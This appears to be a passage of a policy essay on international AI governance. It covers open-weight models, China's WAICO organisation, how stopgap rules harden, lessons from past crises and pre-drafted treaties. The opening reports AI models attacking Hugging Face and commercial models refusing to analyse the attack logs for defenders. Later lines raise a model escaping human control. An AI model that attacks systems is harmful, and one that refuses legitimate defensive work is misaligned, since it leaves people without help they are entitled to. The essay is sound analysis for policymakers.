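The attack on Hugging Face by American models also shows how open models can be useful. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial models refused to process them because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team had to use GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, Forkast reported. Zhipu has not published a safety framework.

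Open weights also protect customers from decisions made elsewhere. The hospitals and banks that lost access to Fable in June would still have had any model they had downloaded. In a poorer country, a university can adapt an open model to a local language without asking an American company for permission or paying for every query.

Open weights give independent researchers evidence that nobody else controls. A scientist who has the weights can study a model's internal activity, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and repeat the experiment years later on the same version. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact METR's report on its closed models. Research on open models is limited, however, because the most capable systems are closed and may behave differently.

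These benefits are considerable, and most do not require a model at the very frontier. A model six months behind the best can still translate documents, analyse logs and support most safety research. But the danger grows with each release and cannot be reversed. This favours judging every open release by what the model can do, wherever its developer is based, and testing the model before publication, while it can still be withheld.

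If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, its developer could delay publishing it until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, and could offer it through a monitored service in the meantime. The developer could also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model reveals less if someone removes its safeguards. This is easier for biological weapons than for hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. Controls are weak after publication. Hosting sites can take a model down and cloud companies can close the accounts of customers who misuse it, but neither can stop someone from running a copy on a private computer.

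No government can impose such a test everywhere, since the EU's rules cover only its own market and China's draft covers only Chinese technology. Once a developer publishes a model from a country that allows it, people in all the others can get it.

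## Whether stopgap arrangements turn into a regime or block one

Testing every powerful open-weight model before release would require rules shared by many states. The default arrangements could grow into such rules or block them, and the history of trade shows that one stopgap can do both. In 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they applied provisionally while they waited for a planned International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional agreement governed much of world trade for the next 47 years. Its members gradually added a secretariat and a way of settling disputes, and in 1995 they built the World Trade Organization on it. But GATT left out employment and cartels, which the original plan had covered, and the WTO still has no general rules on either.

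### How a stopgap hardens

Companies and officials spend money and time on whatever rules exist, which gives them a reason to keep those rules even when better ones are available. Suppose a developer has spent $10 million setting up the tests that one government wants, and spends $5 million a year running them. An international system would also cost $10 million to set up, but only $4 million a year to run. A company starting from scratch would prefer the international system. The developer that already has the national tests in place would save only $1 million a year by switching, so it would need ten years to recover the setup cost, and few people in AI plan that far ahead.

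Similarly, the officials who built the US government's classified tests for frontier models know how to run them and control who sees the results, so they have little reason to replace them with tests that foreign governments helped to write.

The US government and some American companies also gain directly from the present rules. The government collects a quarter of the price of each H200 chip sold to China, and American cloud companies in Southeast Asia are excluded from the chip-rental rule, while their local competitors are not. Both would lose something under a common rule that treated everyone alike, so they can be expected to defend what they have.

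Stopgaps take time to harden, though, and some disappear first. Chesterman uses the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips, to show how much a state's power over AI depends on who is in office. The timing probably mattered as well. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply, so hardly anyone had organised a business around it. By contrast, the chip controls of October 2022 had been running for more than two years when Trump returned to office, and he loosened them but kept the system.

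Chesterman also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, regulators can act easily but know little about the risks, and by the time they understand the risks, acting has become expensive. The same applies to the rules themselves, because a government that waits to see whether an informal arrangement works will find the arrangement harder to replace if it fails.

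Whether a stopgap helps or hinders a later regime probably depends on how much of it the regime can reuse. An international inspectorate could use the testing methods that national AI institutes developed and hire the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Records of who bought which chips would be just as useful. A secret release review is hard to reuse, because other governments cannot adopt criteria they have never seen.

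States that lose from an arrangement and cannot change it from within may set up their own. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this "competitive regime creation" in 2014. China's new AI organisation is the clearest case so far.

### A rival organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

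Five more states, Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By one Chinese estimate, the members cover nearly half the world's territory and population.

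No G7 country has joined, and China is the only member with leading frontier developers. India, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from SESEC's list. But Malaysia and Indonesia are members even though both depend on American chips, so joining does not seem to mean choosing a side.

The "AI partnerships with 28 nations" that Asia Times reported from Shanghai in July probably refer to the 28 states that signed alongside China, since nothing suggests a separate set of deals. The World AI Conference held there that week produced two other documents, one an action plan on AI cooperation and development and the other on the ethical governance of AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

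WAICO's founding agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit other states and international organisations as observers. It can also set up working groups. SESEC describes three priorities: training people and sharing technology with developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards.

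These functions would give other states access and could start work on common standards, but they include no power to test frontier models, inspect developers or limit what anyone builds. WAICO also isn't fully operational yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that China was the first to approve it of the founding members, who by then numbered 38.

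### What the mapping study found

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other bodies and documents a month before the signing. They scored each one's emphasis on certain principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated an overall orientation by adding the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. They also rated how open each body's membership is and counted how many of five basic parts each body had: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

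| | Orientation (−2 to +3) | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Basic parts (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WAICO, as proposed** | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics** | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| **UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel** | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| **Network of AI institutes** | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| **Council of Europe convention** | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| **EU AI Act** | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

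Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined openness to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The UN bodies are just as open but also stress human rights, and the African Union's AI strategy puts development first but covers only one region. The study's separate scale for closing the gap between rich and poor countries also helps explain why WAICO appeals to poorer ones. Six of the eight Western-led bodies scored zero on it, and none scored high.

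The scores involve considerable judgement, and nobody has yet checked whether other coders would assign the same ones. The index adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a body that valued all five equally would score on China's side of zero. Guey and colleagues also had to compare WAICO's promises, which tend to be broader, with legal texts that governments had negotiated line by line.

They predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. SESEC's account confirms the first two. Only three of the 37 members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership. All three predictions were right, though they were fairly safe given which countries China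 had been courting. The agreement has also given WAICO a charter, a defined membership and, on paper, a secretariat, so by the same method it would now have at least three of the five basic parts.

Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO would compete with the Western groups, complement the UN or coordinate developing countries as "a caucus with an address". They thought the last role fitted best.

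Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see more danger in China's diplomacy. Cheap Chinese open-weight models are spreading quickly, and they expect Chinese standards to spread with them, which would raise costs for American companies. Some of those standards are political, such as a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that has a category for content on territorial sovereignty and other sensitive subjects. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that Chinese engagement may have been more performance than substance so far, but they still want Washington to take part in international bodies because staying away would leave Beijing unopposed there.

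The concern about standards is reasonable, but WAICO does not yet block a regime for frontier AI, because it does not try to govern frontier AI. It would become an obstacle if its members adopted tests incompatible with those of the Western AI institutes. Companies would then pay for two sets of tests, and each group of governments would have a reason to defend its own. An early agreement to recognise each other's test results would cost less, and governments could start discussing one through WAICO's provision for observers.

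### One body or many

WAICO has joined many other institutions that deal with AI. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred of them. According to Guey and colleagues' summary of that study, the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only slightly in what they do.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether states should centralise AI governance in one body or leave it scattered across many forums. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It could also make it harder for a state to take each issue to whichever forum suits it best. But it might be slow to change, while scattered forums can experiment and adapt. It would also struggle to combine strict rules with a wide membership, because every strict rule gives some state a reason to stay out. They concluded that much depends on how the central body is designed.

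Governments can learn from experiments only if the forums try different things and somebody compares the results. Researchers could soon make a small comparison of this kind between California and New York, which define a serious incident in the same words but set different deadlines for reporting it. They could look at what each state learns and when. There are few such comparisons to make internationally. If a hundred institutions do much the same work, most of them are repeating an experiment, and a government that sends staff to all their meetings has fewer people left for enforcement.

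Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 article, has since defended a similar view in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He argues that overlapping institutions can learn from each other and reflect a world with several centres of power. Chesterman, reviewing the book, calls this a very optimistic reading and objects that institutional design cannot be separated from power. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and asks who "we" are, since the states and companies with the power to act have no common plan.

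In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, including human rights law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Chesterman's objection applies to both sides of the debate. Forums with no power over developers will learn little from their experiments, however many forums there are, and merging them would not give them any. The number of institutions probably matters less than whether at least one includes the governments that control chips, data centres and AI companies.

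He does note, in favour of weak but inclusive bodies, that human rights rules began with commitments that many states accepted because they demanded little, and became stronger later. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not binding, and the two main treaties based on it came into force only in 1976, 28 years later.

### Do regimes follow crises?

Chesterman writes that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even then the response could be slow. The IAEA did not open until 1957, 12 years after the bombings, and an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in the meantime.

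A list of institutions that followed crises also leaves out the crises that produced little. Three cases with different outcomes give a fairer test.

| | What existed beforehand | What governments built afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval race after the First World War** | Large fleets that rivals could count; no naval arms-control body | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | No inspectors, and no limit on the number of cruisers |
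| **Financial crisis of 2007–08** | Central banks, the G20, the Financial Stability Forum and earlier bank rules | The Financial Stability Board, the Basel III bank rules and new national laws | Poorer countries had little say |
| **COVID-19** | The World Health Organization (WHO) and binding rules on reporting outbreaks | Amended reporting rules and a Pandemic Agreement | Few firm duties to share vaccines or money |

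The Washington treaty fits the claim least well. The war had ended more than three years earlier, and Leicht points out that the cost of the naval race had not been enough to stop it. Agreement became possible when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. The two governments' interests had changed without a new disaster.

The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest warships, and Japan 315,000. France and Italy got less. It worked for a while because battleships were hard to hide. But navies then put more money into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Kaplan warned of the same kind of escape from a limit on perplexity, with developers turning to reinforcement learning instead. In 1930 a second treaty limited the cruisers of the three largest navies. Japan gave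 notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The financial crisis is the best evidence for the claim. More than $2 trillion in assets disappeared, and all the major economies faced failing banks at the same time. Wilkinson and colleagues think this shared harm aligned governments' interests. Experts also understood how trouble at one bank spread to others, and finance officials already had the authority to act quickly.

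After the 2008 financial crisis, governments mostly strengthened the institutions and rules they already had. The Financial Stability Board succeeded a weaker forum, and Basel III was the third version of an existing set of bank rules. One reform scores each of the world's largest banks on how much damage its failure would cause. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. An AI regime could copy this design by requiring stricter safeguards when a model's test results pass a threshold, but the bank rules relied on supervisors who could already demand data from banks.

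COVID-19 killed far more people than the financial crisis but produced much weaker institutions. The official death toll is over 7 million, and estimates of the true toll run from about 19 million to 36 million. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and a WHO without enforcement powers. In 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they find that its guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation is either missing or non-binding.

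Attributing the failure partly to a lack of institutional foundations seems too simple, because the WHO was more than 70 years old and states already had a legal duty to report outbreaks. Finance ministries could lend money and close banks without anyone's permission, whereas the WHO could only advise. A future AI body would therefore need some powers of its own before a crisis, not just a secretariat and a membership list.

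Wilkinson and colleagues add a smaller case that is closer to the AI incidents of 2026. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

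An AI crisis could resemble COVID-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis. Hugging Face could not tell which company's model had attacked it, and governments would find it even harder to agree on the source of a large attack across several countries. The harm would probably also be uneven. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, or the reverse, each government would be more likely to blame the other than to see a shared weakness. A failure that hit banks in both countries at once would make agreement more likely, because both countries would be victims and their financial regulators already know each other.

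A crisis therefore makes a regime more likely, but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Even Chesterman treats the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as swift action that no war prompted. The evidence of climate change has been clear and its damage growing for decades, but action remains difficult.

### A small club whose rules spread

An international regime can develop without a crisis or a worldwide treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force did. The G7 leaders founded it in Paris in 1989 out of concern about drug money. It began with 16 members and published 40 recommendations against money laundering in 1990. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies that work with it.

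The rules spread through repeated reviews, in which officials from several countries examine another country's laws and how well its authorities apply them, then publish a report. A country with serious gaps agrees on a plan to fix them, and risks being put on the task force's public list if it falls behind. The first list, published in 2000, named 15 countries and territories. It was influential because the task force's members included the main financial centres.

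The task force was also ready when a crisis came. It already had the examiners and the lists, and it issued new recommendations on terrorist financing within two months of the September 2001 attacks. China stayed outside for the first 18 years and joined in 2007, so a club can begin without a great power and still attract it later.

In AI, a comparable club would need something outsiders want. A group that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could influence most of the supply of advanced chips. It could review how each country oversees its developers and ease chip sales to countries that do well in the review. Without the United States, which hosts most of the developers, the group would have much less to offer. The main obstacle at present is that Washington has preferred to bargain with one government at a time.

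The model also has drawbacks. Countries outside the task force had to adopt rules they had not written, and many banks stopped serving charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries because checking them was not worth the expense. An AI club could have a similar effect if chip makers refused to sell to whole countries rather than check individual customers. That would give those countries another reason to look to Shanghai.

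### Agreements kept in the drawer

Leicht thinks researchers should mostly stop designing institutions to be in place before powerful AI arrives, because interests conflict too much now and will have changed again by the time anyone signs a treaty. Leicht instead expects narrow agreements that respond to events, such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue group, or a race that has become too expensive for its leaders. Heads of government would negotiate these agreements in a hurry, and they would have many small opportunities to do so rather than one big one.

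Leicht's main model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one country's nuclear programme and won support from China and Russia as well as the West. Iran mostly complied, but the deal did not last because the United States withdrew in 2018. Leicht uses the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Leaders negotiated it under public pressure to punish Germany and sidelined their experts, and Leicht blames the treaty for helping to destroy the Weimar Republic.

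The incidents of summer 2026 happened after Leicht wrote, and they partly test Leicht's predictions. Within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, governments produced the joint call for mandatory testing, the White House accord, the US–China incident channel and the Paris Call. These measures were quick and narrow in scope, much as Leicht predicted. But each is voluntary or lacks working rules, so either the incidents were too small to change the great powers' interests or nobody had a usable text ready.

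To avoid another Versailles, Leicht wants people to draft short, modular proposals in advance, in the language of the officials who would use them, so that a leader at a late-night summit could take one useful part without accepting the rest. Leicht also wants governments in countries that often host or broker negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn enough about AI to help when the time comes.

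Wilkinson and colleagues work out the preparations in more detail. They point to an American-led draft on cutting the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments could agree on it. When the politics changed, the draft helped governments conclude the Kigali Amendment fairly quickly in 2016. A draft for AI would set its scope and main duties in advance, leave room to adapt it to the particular crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

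They also recommend giving the national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis, including forming joint teams that could travel to diagnose an incident. Governments would write emergency powers into law beforehand, with defined triggers and court review. Developers would build ways to shut models down, and companies would agree on how to share information, even with competitors. Joint investigations would also matter because the pandemic response lacked an agreed account of the cause.

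Most of these measures are cheap and would be useful even if no treaty followed. Giving the institutes a crisis role looks like the best first step, because they already have staff, contacts and some access to models. Their network has no mandate to respond to crises today, and governments would have to decide who could call on it.

The reactive approach works poorly for disasters that governments cannot repair or respond to afterwards. Governments could rebuild the banking system after 2008, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already copied, and governments might be unable to negotiate after a model had permanently escaped human control. Reactive agreements suit harms that start small and repeat, such as cyberattacks. For harms that could be irreversible the first time, governments need at least a few limits in force beforehand, however hard those are to agree.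 Red lines on systems that nobody could control or contain are a good candidate, and Chesterman describes their absence as the global gap in AI governance.

### How a deliberate regime could be worse

A regime that governments designed deliberately could still be bad. An international body with the power to license training or close data centres would have more control over AI than any single government has now. Whoever gained influence over it could use that control against rival companies or political opponents. Its members would also have to agree on what counts as safe. If the Chinese government insisted on its view of political content, a common safety standard could become a tool of censorship.

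Emergencies make stopgap arrangements more likely to become entrenched, because people accept powers in a crisis that they would otherwise refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues note that critics say the response to the financial crisis entrenched the dominance of unelected experts and regulators.

Rules can also outlive the conditions they were written for. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with a spouse. A national legislature can correct such a mistake with one vote, but amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five still hold the seats they received in 1945.

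Treaties often favour the countries that are ahead when they sign. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, and India, which tested one in 1974, has never joined. An AI treaty that capped everyone at the current frontier would let American and Chinese companies keep what they have built while others stopped short of it. Many governments would see that as a permanent ranking, much as Japanese naval officers saw the warship ratios in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

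These objections are serious, but most of them also apply to the default arrangements. The US government cut off the world's access to two models with one letter, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk depends on a quantity of computing that may soon be a poor indicator of risk. Incumbents already write many of their own rules. But a bad national rule affects fewer people than a bad international one and leaves other countries free to show that something else works better. Cihon, Maas and Kemp similarly warned that locking in an inadequate central body could be worse than leaving governance scattered.

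Drafters can reduce this danger. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could let its members update tests by a similar vote and require an amendment for any new power over developers.
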